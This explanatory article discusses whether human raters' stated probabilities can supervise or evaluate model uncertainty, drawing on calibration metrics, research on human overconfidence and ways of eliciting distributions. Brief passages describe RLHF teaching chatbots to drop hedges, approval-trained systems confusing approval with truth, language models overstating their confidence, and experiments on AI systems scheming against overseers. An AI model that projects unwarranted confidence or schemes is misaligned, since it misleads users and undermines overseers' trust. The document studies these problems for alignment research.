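# Human raters' probability judgments as a supervision signal for model uncertainty

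## What does it mean to teach a model uncertainty with human probabilities?

AI models learn a great deal from people's judgments. A rater, someone who labels data or judges a model's output, might mark a photograph "truck" or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Most labelling projects collect only these judgments, but a rater can also give a stated probability, such as "70% sure this is a truck". Developers could use these numbers to teach a model how confident to be, or to check whether its confidence makes sense. Whether they should depends on how well people state probabilities and on what the numbers measure, which isn't as obvious as it seems.

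### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the days to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, about 70% should turn out wet. It is a property of a whole set of forecasts, since a single rainy day cannot show whether 70% was right. For models the usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin B counting in proportion to its size:

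ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then makes 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is ten points in the first bin and zero in the second. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.05.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence gives no clue about which answers are wrong. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model has zero calibration error if it always reports its own average accuracy as its confidence.

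Two other scores apply to each forecast separately, and for both, lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Saying 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same two cases score 0.36 and 1.20. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true belief. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21. If they say 90% to sound surer, they can expect 0.25.

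Developers also train classifiers on the log score, which they call cross-entropy loss. They supply a target distribution, and training moves the model's output towards it, because the loss is smallest when the two are equal. The target can be a hard label, which puts all the probability on one answer, such as [1, 0, 0] for three classes, or a soft label, which spreads the probability, such as [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. Hard labels push outputs towards 100%, which Valdenegro-Toro gives as one reason why ordinary classifiers are overconfident.

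### One truck, three numbers

Suppose ten raters look at a grainy photograph, and each is 60% sure that it shows a truck, with a van as the only alternative. When asked for a single answer, all ten say "truck". Suppose also that a check of many similar photographs found that 75% of them show trucks. The vote share, which is the fraction of raters who chose an answer when each gave just one, is 100%. The mean stated probability is 60%, and the frequency of truth is 75%. These figures differ because a vote looks the same whether the rater is certain or barely leaning, and because these raters were somewhat underconfident.

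A developer could train a model on any of the three numbers. Over many such photographs, a model that had learned one of them would score as follows against the truth, depending on the number.

| Probability of "truck" that the model reports | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (vote share) | 0.25 | 0.25 | infinite |
| 60% (mean stated probability) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 75% (frequency of truth) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

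75% scores best on every measure if the goal is to predict whether the object is a truck. The 0.05 gap between the last two log scores is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same.

The ranking of the models changes if their job is to predict how the next rater will vote. The best report is then 100%, which gets a Brier score of zero, compared with 0.06 for the model that reports 75% and 0.16 for the one that reports 60%. A company may want this kind of prediction to forecast how its content moderators will rule, since the ruling is the outcome in that case. The 60% is the right target for a tool that decides when to show a human operator more evidence, because the tool has to predict how unsure the operator will be. Users of a chatbot that answers factual questions mostly need a probability that matches how often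 such claims are true.

Getting from the raters' numbers to 75% takes extra information. Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities after collection to match observed frequencies; with enough checked photographs, a developer would learn to read this group's 60% as 75%. Pooling, which combines several raters' answers into one probability, can produce overconfidence if it treats the raters as independent. If trucks and vans were equally common and each rater had an independent 60% chance of being right, ten votes for a truck would give odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or a probability of about 98%. The real figure can be as low as 75% because all ten raters see the same grainy photograph and tend to make the same mistakes. Elicitation, the procedure for getting a person to state a probability, can also affect the result, since the same person may give different numbers with a slider than with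 a bet.

Researchers use vote shares as probabilities. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, calls the share of votes for a category its "empirical vote probability". It measures disagreement by the entropy of those shares and compares this with the entropy of the model's output. The entropy of the votes is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are spread evenly. The truck photograph therefore has an entropy of zero, because all the raters chose the same category, even though every one of them was in doubt.

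People can also disagree without either side feeling unsure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), raters judged whether a statement follows from a text or an image, and gave their confidence on a six-point scale. Their confidence was highest on items where everyone agreed, and lower but still fairly high on items where they split. The paper therefore treats confidence and disagreement as related, complementary signals.

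### Ignorance and ambiguity

Raters can give the same "60%" for different reasons. A grainy photograph may have too little detail for anyone to identify what it shows. Raters also hesitate over a sharp photograph of an unusual farm vehicle, though a mechanic would not.

The standard distinction is between data (or "aleatoric") uncertainty, which more information cannot remove, and model (or "epistemic") uncertainty, which it can. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates model uncertainty with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which does badly on cats until it is trained on more of them. The lecture notes classify disagreement among raters as data uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats labelling as a kind of measurement and makes a finer distinction, in which disagreement indicates uncertainty in the item itself, while a rater's low confidence or poor reliability indicates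 measurement noise.

Neither way of sorting is reliable in general. Raters may disagree about the farm vehicle because some of them don't know the machine, in which case a better-informed panel would converge. Human label variation is the usual term for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differing views as well as mistakes, and a tally of votes doesn't show how much comes from each.

Even the 75% holds only for someone who cannot tell the photographs in that group apart. A model that uses wheel spacing might split them into a half that is all trucks and a half that is evenly mixed, and report 100% for the first and 50% for the second. It would be just as calibrated, and its Brier score would fall from 0.19 to 0.125.

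The model and the raters may also be ignorant of different things. People may be certain about something the model has barely met in training, and a soft label of 99% then trains the model to be more confident than its error rate justifies. Or the raters may be unsure about something the model could predict reliably, and a label of 60% then trains it to be unnecessarily doubtful. Valdenegro-Toro observes that data uncertainty can have target labels, such as a crowd's distribution of answers, but model uncertainty has none because it depends entirely on the model. If so, raters' probabilities can supervise only part of a model's uncertainty, however good the raters are.

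### Four uses of a rater's doubt

The most direct use of these judgments is as a training target. A developer can average the ten stated probabilities into a soft label, [0.6, 0.4], or make the label from the raters' votes, which here gives [1, 0]. The image collection CIFAR-10S uses individual raters' stated probabilities, and CIFAR-10H uses many raters' votes. Label smoothing is a cheap alternative that doesn't require asking raters anything. It takes a small amount of probability, typically 0.1, from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all the classes, so it softens the label of a crisp picture of a truck exactly as much as that of a grainy one. Valdenegro-Toro thinks having several raters per item is worth the higher cost, because the model then has a chance to learn which items people find ambiguous.

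Confidence can also serve as a weight on labels. Each label stays hard, but a doubtful one counts for less. Unlike a soft label, a weight doesn't change the training target when all the raters agree. If all ten "truck" votes count at 0.6 each, the loss shrinks, but its minimum is still at 100% truck. Weights can change the target when raters disagree. If six raters vote "truck" at 55% confidence and four vote "van" at 90%, a plain count gives truck 60%, while the weighted count is 3.3 against 3.6, which gives truck 48% and flips the majority.

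Raters' judgments can also serve as the standard for testing a finished model. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) takes up Baan and colleagues' objection that ECE needs a correct label, and there is no unique one where raters genuinely disagree. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on every image in a set, and a model reports 60% for the more popular answer. If the majority answer counts as correct, the model is right every time and looks underconfident by 40 points. The paper instead draws one label for each image at random from the raters' distribution. Graded that way, the same model is perfectly calibrated, and one that reports 95% is overconfident by 35 points. The paper adds the Brier and log scores, which get worse as the model's output moves away from the raters' full distribution. These tests make sense where the raters' distribution is the truth. It isn't for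 the truck photograph, so a test against the votes would penalize a model for reporting the correct 75%.

Raters' preferences affect how much doubt a model expresses, even though no one states a probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a process in which raters evaluate concrete outputs and a scoring function learns from their evaluations. Developers then train the chatbot to produce outputs that this function, called the reward model, scores highly. If raters prefer "That is a truck" to "That is probably a truck", the reward model gives the flat statement a higher score and the chatbot becomes more likely to phrase things that way. Raters do seem to mark down hedges such as "probably", so a developer can teach overconfidence without intending to.

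### Why the question is open now

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a problem with one way of aligning an AI system, that is, getting it reliably to do what people want. The method is to ask people a very large number of questions and train the system on their answers. But people answer badly because they have biases, they lack knowledge of the field, and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, are too big for anyone to think through. More capable systems make this worse because they can give plausible answers with errors that raters will miss. A system that learns only from human approval may not learn to distinguish what is true from what people approve of.

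Irving and Askell would count a system as aligned if it recognises what it does not know and either chooses actions that work out however the uncertainty resolves or hands the question back to people. They also saw that combining raters' judgments can make them better or worse. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if eleven independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 75% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. They warned that probabilities may be harder to combine than votes.

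The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has since funded research on such questions. Its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, included cognitive science among the fields it funded. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, applications are closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. One open problem in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda is whether weighting training signals by raters' confidence would improve alignment. The weighting could discount choices that a rater felt unsure of, or discount raters who are poorly calibrated. Another open problem is whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted responses would help.

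The agenda also specifies a setting in which someone could in principle establish the quality of the model's outputs, even if not right away, and the model has more expertise on the task than its raters. So of the three numbers in the truck example, the target is the frequency of truth. But a rater's doubt is also hardest to use in this setting. The agenda gives the example of a person who judges code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If that person says "50%", the number reflects what they know more than how likely the code is to run. Giving that judgment less weight removes noise but also reduces supervision on work that people cannot check.

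In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues place such difficulties among five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the rater's expertise. They argue that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, yet the cognitive and social properties of those judgments have been studied very little. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, asks what feedback signals measure, given that irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and anchors skew their numerical estimates.

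Breaking a hard task into smaller ones does not avoid this problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current schemes for supervising stronger systems assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. But experts are likely to disagree on some pieces, perhaps including how much a given experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its overseers). The paper also warns that research results can share errors, and that anyone who combines them as if they were independent will reach an overconfident verdict on the system, much as ten votes for a truck turn into 98%.

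## How well do people's stated probabilities match how often they are right?

The ten raters in the truck example were underconfident, since they said 60% about photographs that showed trucks 75% of the time. Psychologists who ask real people for probabilities usually find overconfidence instead. The amount depends heavily on the questions, and some overconfidence would appear even if everyone's private beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

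### From answers to a curve

*Calibration of Probabilities*, a survey by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976, updated 1982), explains how to draw a calibration curve. The experimenter collects many stated probabilities on questions with known answers and sorts them into ranges, such as 60–69%. For each range, the experimenter then plots the share of answers that were right against the average stated probability. A well-calibrated person's points fall on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence (for example, people said 80% but were right 70% of the time), and points above it show underconfidence.

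Most of the classic experiments use two-choice questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants pick an answer and then give a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. Because they can't go below 50%, a group that gets fewer than half its answers right will always be overconfident. The alternative is to present a statement and let people give the probability that it is true on the full scale from 0% to 100%.

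A smooth calibration curve takes hundreds of answers, so researchers usually pool many people's answers, which can hide large differences between individuals. In one hearing experiment, four listeners did 1,200 trials each, and only one was even roughly calibrated. Badly chosen questions can also distort the curve. Many people wrongly think potatoes are native to Ireland rather than Bolivia, and a short quiz full of such questions will make nearly everyone look overconfident.

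### Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe how people are typically right less often than their stated probabilities imply. When people say 70%, they are right about 60% of the time. When they say 90%, they are right about 75% of the time, and when they say they are certain, about 80%. Participants trusted the answers they called certain enough to risk money on them.

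Calibration seems to depend little on who answers. In an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forty members of the armed forces answered fifty questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They were markedly overconfident whether they stated probabilities or odds. British students and the staff of an American research institute produced very similar calibration curves.

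People are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In two tasks that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff chose to be extremely hard, participants judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, or whether a share price would be up or down three weeks later. They got 53% and 47% right, about what guessing would give, and their stated probabilities were unrelated to their accuracy. Across 16 experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but the average stated probability ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two rose and fell together (the correlation was 0.91), so people do notice when questions get harder, but they don't lower their probabilities enough.

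Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested whether experts are better calibrated. They gave psychology graduate students fifty questions on psychology and fifty on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on psychology. Expertise seems to help by making more answers right, so a developer shouldn't expect an expert's "80%" to be more reliable than a layperson's when both find the questions equally hard.

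Some groups do much better. Weather forecasters, who state probabilities every day for years, are quite well calibrated. A group of 150 Israeli students with no such practice also did well when they gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. Their calibration curve ran close to the diagonal for most of its length. The review gives no explanation beyond raising the possibility that Israelis have a special talent for it.

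### Trick questions

One explanation for results like these is that quiz writers like surprising facts. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that people answer general knowledge questions with rules of thumb, such as guessing that the more famous of two cities is the larger. These rules work well in ordinary life, and people's confidence roughly matches how often the rules are right. A quiz that favours the exceptions lowers accuracy without lowering confidence. When Gigerenzer and colleagues drew pairs of German cities at random, participants got 72% right and showed almost no overconfidence. On typical quiz questions they got 53% right and were overconfident.

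Critics replied that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could account for the difference. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this by gathering results from 95 sets of hand-picked questions and 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% on both kinds of set, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked sets and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by nine points on the former and one point on the latter. On hard sets of equal difficulty, with 65% correct on average, people were ten points overconfident on the hand-picked sets and five points on the random ones. The way questions are selected therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, but it doesn't explain all of the overconfidence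 on hard questions.

A random sample of photographs for raters to label resembles the random question sets. But developers often send raters the items that a model got wrong or that earlier raters disagreed about, and a normally reliable impression is more likely to mislead raters on those. The same raters could be well calibrated on the random sample and overconfident on the selected items.

### How much is random error?

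Research on how people revise their opinions had found them underconfident, while calibration research had found them overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that both results can come from the same data if people hold well-calibrated beliefs but report them with some random error.

Suppose raters privately give 100 claims a 60% chance of being true and another 100 an 80% chance. Their beliefs are exactly right, so 60 claims in the first group and 80 in the second are true. But a quarter of the time, a rater mistakenly reports the other number. Of the 100 claims reported at 80%, 75 come from the 80% group and 25 from the 60% group. Only 75% of these claims are true, so the raters look overconfident. If we instead group the claims by their real chance of being true, those with an 80% chance get an average report of 75%,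 and the same raters look underconfident.

The two ways of grouping call for opposite corrections. A developer with a single report of 80% should lower it to 75%. If many raters judge the same claim with independent errors and their reports average 75%, the developer should raise that average to 80%. A correction designed for single reports can therefore make averaged soft labels less accurate.

Slips like these bend the calibration curve but don't change the average report, which still matches the share of true claims at 70% across all 200 claims. Errors near the ends of the scale can change the average, because they can go in only one direction. Someone who is certain can only slip downwards from 100%, and someone who is guessing on a two-choice question can only slip upwards from 50%. This pulls reports towards the middle of the scale. Juslin and colleagues estimated that this effect alone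 would make people look about six points overconfident when they are guessing and six points underconfident when they get everything right.

They also described a statistical problem. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so luck that raises measured accuracy lowers measured overconfidence by the same amount. If several groups are all 75% confident and would be right 75% of the time in the long run, some may score 80% on a short test by luck and look five points underconfident, while others score 70% and look five points overconfident. A plot of overconfidence against accuracy would then show a perfect hard-easy effect, though no group is biased. In the randomly drawn question sets from Juslin's laboratory, each ten-point drop in accuracy went with about six more points of overconfidence before correction. Correcting for both problems reduced this to two points, with a margin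 of error that included zero.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, mathematically derived the conditions under which the hard-easy effect appears. He concluded that all types of judges will show it in nearly all realistic cases, so finding it reveals little about how people think.

Random error doesn't explain all overconfidence. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who attribute overconfidence to random error use the word to mean something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain, and that some overconfidence remains when questions are sampled at random. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments designed to separate real bias from statistical effects. They still found overconfidence overall, but it was slight on two-choice questions and strong when people had to give a range that would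 probably contain the right number. Overconfidence also varied with the subject of the questions, but not with their difficulty, and some people were consistently more overconfident than others.

These results are fairly encouraging for the simplest rating task, in which a rater chooses between two labels for a randomly drawn item and says how sure they are. The average error on this task may be only a few points. The large errors in the early studies came mostly from selected questions. But individual probabilities can't always be taken literally, because people sometimes use the scale in ways its designer didn't intend.

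### When 50% means "no idea"

Surveys that ask for the chance of an unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, often get an unusually large number of answers of exactly 50. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to people who use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. The excess disappeared when the form listed response options instead of asking people to supply a number themselves.

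A few answers of 50% from raters who have no idea can badly distort an average. Suppose five raters judge the chance that a piece of medical advice will cause serious harm. If four informed raters say 1% and the fifth has no idea and says 50%, the mean is about 11%, eleven times what the informed raters said, while the median is still 1%.

Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked for ways to redistribute the surplus answers of 50% over other numbers. That may be good enough for a survey, which needs only the overall distribution, but it doesn't show a developer which particular answers to distrust. A follow-up question might identify them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also asked whether each number was a good estimate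 or whether the respondent did not know the chances. Raters could answer the same question whenever they say 50%.

### Rounding

People also round their answers, which does little harm in the middle of the scale. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a probability by at most five percentage points, which adds at most 0.0025 to a calibrated rater's expected Brier score. Rounding also loses little information, since Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that people act as if they could distinguish much finer degrees of doubt than they really can.

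Rounding matters more near 0% and 100%. Their review includes a study in which 20 students spread probabilities over the four options of each question in a 20-question exam. On 77% of the questions, a student put 100% on one option, and 98.7% of those answers were right. These roughly 300 answers were very well calibrated by most standards, but a few were wrong, and each of those gets an infinite penalty under the log score. A developer who trained on these answers would do better to treat "100%" as 98% or 99%. Rounding can also cause large relative errors in very small probabilities. For example, rounding 0.1% up to 1% overstates the risk tenfold.

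### Totals above 100%

A rater's probabilities can also depend on how the form describes the options. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory each description has some "support", which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

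P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People generally judge an event to be more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. "Death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" sounds more likely than "death in an accident", though both cover the same deaths.

Suppose a rater looks at a photograph that must show a truck, a van or a bus, and the support for these is 6, 3 and 3. "Not a truck" should have a support of 6, since it covers the van and the bus, but the vaguer phrase brings less to mind and gets only 4. The rater therefore gives "truck" a probability of 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. If "not a van" and "not a bus" each have a support of 7 instead of 9, "van" and "bus" get 30% each. The three probabilities then add up to 120%, but the probabilities of each option and its negation still add up to 100%, as with 60% for "truck" and 40% for "not a truck".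 Tversky and Koehler found both patterns in their experiments.

A developer can divide the rater's three numbers (60%, 30% and 30%) by 1.2 to get a valid soft label of 50%, 25% and 25%. But if the form had offered only "truck" and "something else", the same rater's label for "truck" on the same photograph would have been 60%. Rescaling makes the numbers add up to 100%, but it doesn't show whether 50% or 60% is right. It may help to ask how many out of a hundred similar photographs would show a truck, since Tversky and Koehler found that totals exceeded 100% by less when people judged frequencies.

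### Are people surer when they are right?

A rater who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is calibrated, but these probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong. The same is true of a model that always reports its average accuracy. Identifying likely errors requires discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities when right than when wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this metacognitive sensitivity and also treats it as separate from calibration in models' confidence.

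The Brier score rewards both. Lichtenstein and colleagues present a formula by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that separates them:

Brier = c(1 − c) + Σ (n/N)(r − a)² − Σ (n/N)(a − c)²

Here c is the share of all N answers that are right, n is the number of answers with stated probability r, and a is the share of those n answers that are right. The middle term measures miscalibration. The last term measures discrimination, and it lowers the score because more discrimination is better.

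A rater who always says 70% and gets 70 out of 100 questions right is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second rater also gets 70 right, but says 95% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then says 65% on the other 50 and gets 25 right. This rater is ten points overconfident on average but has a better score of about 0.18, because miscalibration adds only 0.0125 while discrimination subtracts 0.04. If a developer learned to read the second rater's 95% as 90% and 65% as 50%, the score would improve to 0.17, whereas no such adjustment could improve the first rater's score.

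People tend to be more confident when they are more accurate, but the relationship can be weak. In *In What Sense is P(A|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?*, Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2010) had 60 students watch a simulated vending machine give out 20 sweets of different colours and shapes. The students then estimated the percentage of each kind and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Higher confidence went with smaller errors for every type of question and every version of the machine, with roughly 20% less error for each extra point. But the correlations were only between −0.13 and −0.32. If raters' confidence in labelling is about this informative, weighting labels by confidence will help somewhat, but many confident answers will still be far off.

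### Online raters and language models

More recent studies test the people who do much of the rating, and some compare them with models. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested 1,364 participants. In one group, people initially got 62.4% of answers right and were 68.5% confident on average, a gap of about 6 points. After they saw a language model's answers and its stated confidence, their accuracy rose to 69.9% but their confidence rose to 84.5%, which widened the gap to about 15 points. Raters who consult a chatbot while they work may therefore become more overconfident even as their labels improve.

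PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* describes a study in which 216 workers from the online labour platform Amazon Mechanical Turk took a 60-question test on politics and rated their confidence in each answer. The finding in the title may well be real, but the problem that Juslin and colleagues described applies here too. People who score low partly through bad luck will look overconfident, so a plot of overconfidence against score exaggerates the pattern.

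Language models are also mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people and models doing the same task both tend to be overconfident, and can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) collected confidence judgments from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. Once they removed the items on which all the models agreed, differences in confidence no longer matched differences in performance. The models' confidence seems to depend on a shared estimate of which questions are hard, and little on which ones each particular model can answer. A developer therefore might not get better probabilities by asking a model instead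 of a rater.

Forecasting studies offer more direct comparisons, although their Brier scores, where lower is better, combine calibration with discrimination. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from 2024 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. The best model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.149 for a human crowd, but it took the crowd's score from earlier work, so the questions may not have been the same. Models in that study were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely.

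*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that people forecast far better than language models on 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability. The final market price scored 0.098 (lower is better), while the average of several models scored 0.266, which is worse than saying 50% every time. The final price reflected news from after the models' training data ended, but even at each model's cutoff date, the model's score was 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's. The newest model's training data ended in August 2025, so the result may not hold for current models. A market price also pools the views of people who chose to bet on a question, and a single rater working through assigned items would probably do much worse.

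Some researchers avoid asking raters for numbers. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 online raters images of handwritten and computer-generated digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. They chose this format because, they argue, people are poorly calibrated when they give numerical estimates. Part of their evidence is the contrast that Klayman and colleagues found, but that counts against asking for ranges much more than against asking for a single probability. The format also still requires a number, because someone has to decide how much weight to give "unsure". Pavlovic and colleagues tried counting it as much as a "yes" and half as much, so the soft label depends partly on a weight chosen by the researchers, not the raters.

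## Can non-experts describe a whole distribution?

A single probability is enough when an answer is either right or wrong, but many judgments have more than two possible outcomes. A rater may have to divide 100% among several kinds of object, as raters did for CIFAR-10S, or estimate how many factual errors a long chatbot answer contains. A complete reply is a distribution, which gives a probability to every outcome. Non-experts can describe a distribution surprisingly well if they have just seen a large sample and the form is easy to use, but raters who judge a model's answers usually have no such sample.

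### Four ways to ask

Suppose a developer wants to know how many errors a rater expects in a chatbot's answer. The rater could state percentiles, such as the number of errors they think the answer has only a 10% chance of exceeding. The developer could instead list fixed ranges, called bins, such as "none", "one or two" and "three or more", and ask for the probability of each. In a more visual version, the rater stacks 100 balls, each worth 1%, in the bins, so the total is always 100% and the rater can think in counts instead of percentages. The rater could also draw a curve over the possible numbers of errors, and software would convert its height into probabilities.

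Percentiles leave the most room for confusion, because a rater can give a 90th percentile that is lower than the median, which no distribution allows. Raters can't make this mistake when they show the distribution by stacking balls.

### A hundred numbers in a minute

Researchers rarely know what a person ought to believe, so they can't easily tell whether that person has described a distribution well. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, solved this problem by controlling what people saw. They asked 619 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine an enormous bag of balls numbered from 1 to 10. The workers then saw the numbers on 100 of the balls, one at a time for 0.6 seconds each, and had to describe the numbers they would expect on another 100 balls from the bag.

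One group stacked 100 virtual balls in ten bins. Other groups answered direct questions about the average, a range that would probably contain the next ball, or percentiles. To avoid the technical term, the percentile questions asked, for instance, for the value of the 90th ball if all 100 were lined up from smallest to largest. The numbers came from six distributions, some symmetrical and others heavily lopsided. The table compares the two methods on seven percentiles.

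| | Balls in bins | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error of one person's answer | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Average error of the group's mean answer | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Change in the mean answer when the same numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

People who watched the numbers and answered direct questions did worse than a blind guess. Their average error was 2.09, while someone who ignored the screen and put ten balls in every bin would have had an average error of about 1.8. We can calculate this second figure because the paper lists how often each number appeared.

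Those people had still learned something. Only about 40% of them gave seven values that rose in a consistent order, and the rest had apparently misunderstood the task. Among that 40%, the average error was only 26% larger than with the balls, and the group's mean answer was just as accurate. These were probably the more careful participants, so the comparison favors the direct questions, but it suggests that many of the large errors came from the question format.

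Goldstein and Rothschild considered the possibility that people knew the distribution poorly and that using the balls corrected their errors. They doubted this because people did better with the balls on all ten measures. Someone who hadn't noticed the distribution's lopsided shape would find it hard to reproduce it with any response format. Still, having to place all 100 balls may also help people remember, by making them search their memory for rare values that a quick answer would miss.

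The result also applies when a developer wants only an average. People who stated the mean directly made errors 70% larger than those in means calculated from the stacks of balls. The developer may therefore do better to collect the whole distribution and calculate the average from it.

### Choosing a form

In *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, Crosetto and De Haan (2023) asked 372 Mechanical Turk workers to copy target distributions. Each target stayed on the screen, so the task didn't test memory, and participants earned more for closer copies. They had 15 or 45 seconds for each of 24 targets, which varied in shape and had 7, 15 or 30 bins.

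Each participant used one of four tools. Two of them were a box for typing a number for each bin and a slider for each bin. The third let people draw a curve by clicking and dragging points, and the fourth was a ready-made bell curve with three handles, modelled on the one on the forecasting website Metaculus. The score was

accuracy = 100 × (1 − Σ |p − t|)

where p is the probability that the participant gave a bin and t is the target's. A score of 60 means that 20% of the probability was in the wrong bins, because each misplaced point counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

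| Tool | Accuracy overall | With 7 bins | With 30 bins | Screens with almost no effort (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn curve | 61 | 69 | 52 | 1.0 |
| Sliders | 49 | 70 | 26 | 1.5 |
| Bell curve with handles | 47 | 48 | 48 | 11.4 |
| Typed numbers | 43 | 64 | 20 | 4.1 |

The drawn curve did best overall because it worked well with many bins. With seven bins, the sliders were just as good, and among people who made an effort on nearly every screen, typed numbers did best of the three, at 74. So a rater choosing among a handful of labels doesn't need a drawing tool, though people give up on typing more often. The bell curve did poorly partly because participants could earn some money by leaving it in its starting position.

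A tedious form can also make people look certain when they aren't. Crosetto and De Haan asked the same participants to predict the highest temperature in New York on a date two weeks away, with 31 bins to fill. Among those who answered, 8.5% of the slider users and 6.7% of the typists put all their probability in one two-degree bin. Nobody who drew a curve did. It is hard to believe anyone was certain of the temperature to within two degrees, but a developer who trained a model on these answers would treat them as completely certain.

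This test did not include balls in bins. *Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared that method with sliders in ten studies with 14,553 participants in total. Balls in bins gave more accurate distributions, except that results were mixed when most of the probability belonged in the low bins. Slider users tended to start with the lowest bins and put too much probability there, which does little harm when most of it belongs there. The paper's supplement shows that when the researchers reversed the order of the sliders, the sliders did worse on the opposite kind of distribution.

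The differences were modest. One measure in the supplement is the largest gap, across all values, between the true probability of getting that value or less and a participant's estimate of it. For symmetrical distributions in the first study, this gap averaged 0.15 with balls and 0.18 with sliders. Either tool may be good enough for a rough soft label, but the order of the options can introduce a bias that averaging over more raters won't remove.

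### Ranges that are too narrow

Sometimes a developer needs only a range, such as "between two and six errors", that has a 90% chance of containing the true number. People are bad at giving these ranges. Goldstein and Rothschild cite Lichtenstein and colleagues' finding that 90% ranges often contain the truth in half of cases or fewer. In Goldstein and Rothschild's own study, when participants answered direct questions, ranges that should have covered 80% of the balls covered only 48% to 65% on average, depending on the question and on whether inconsistent answers were counted. Ranges calculated from the stacks of balls covered 82%.

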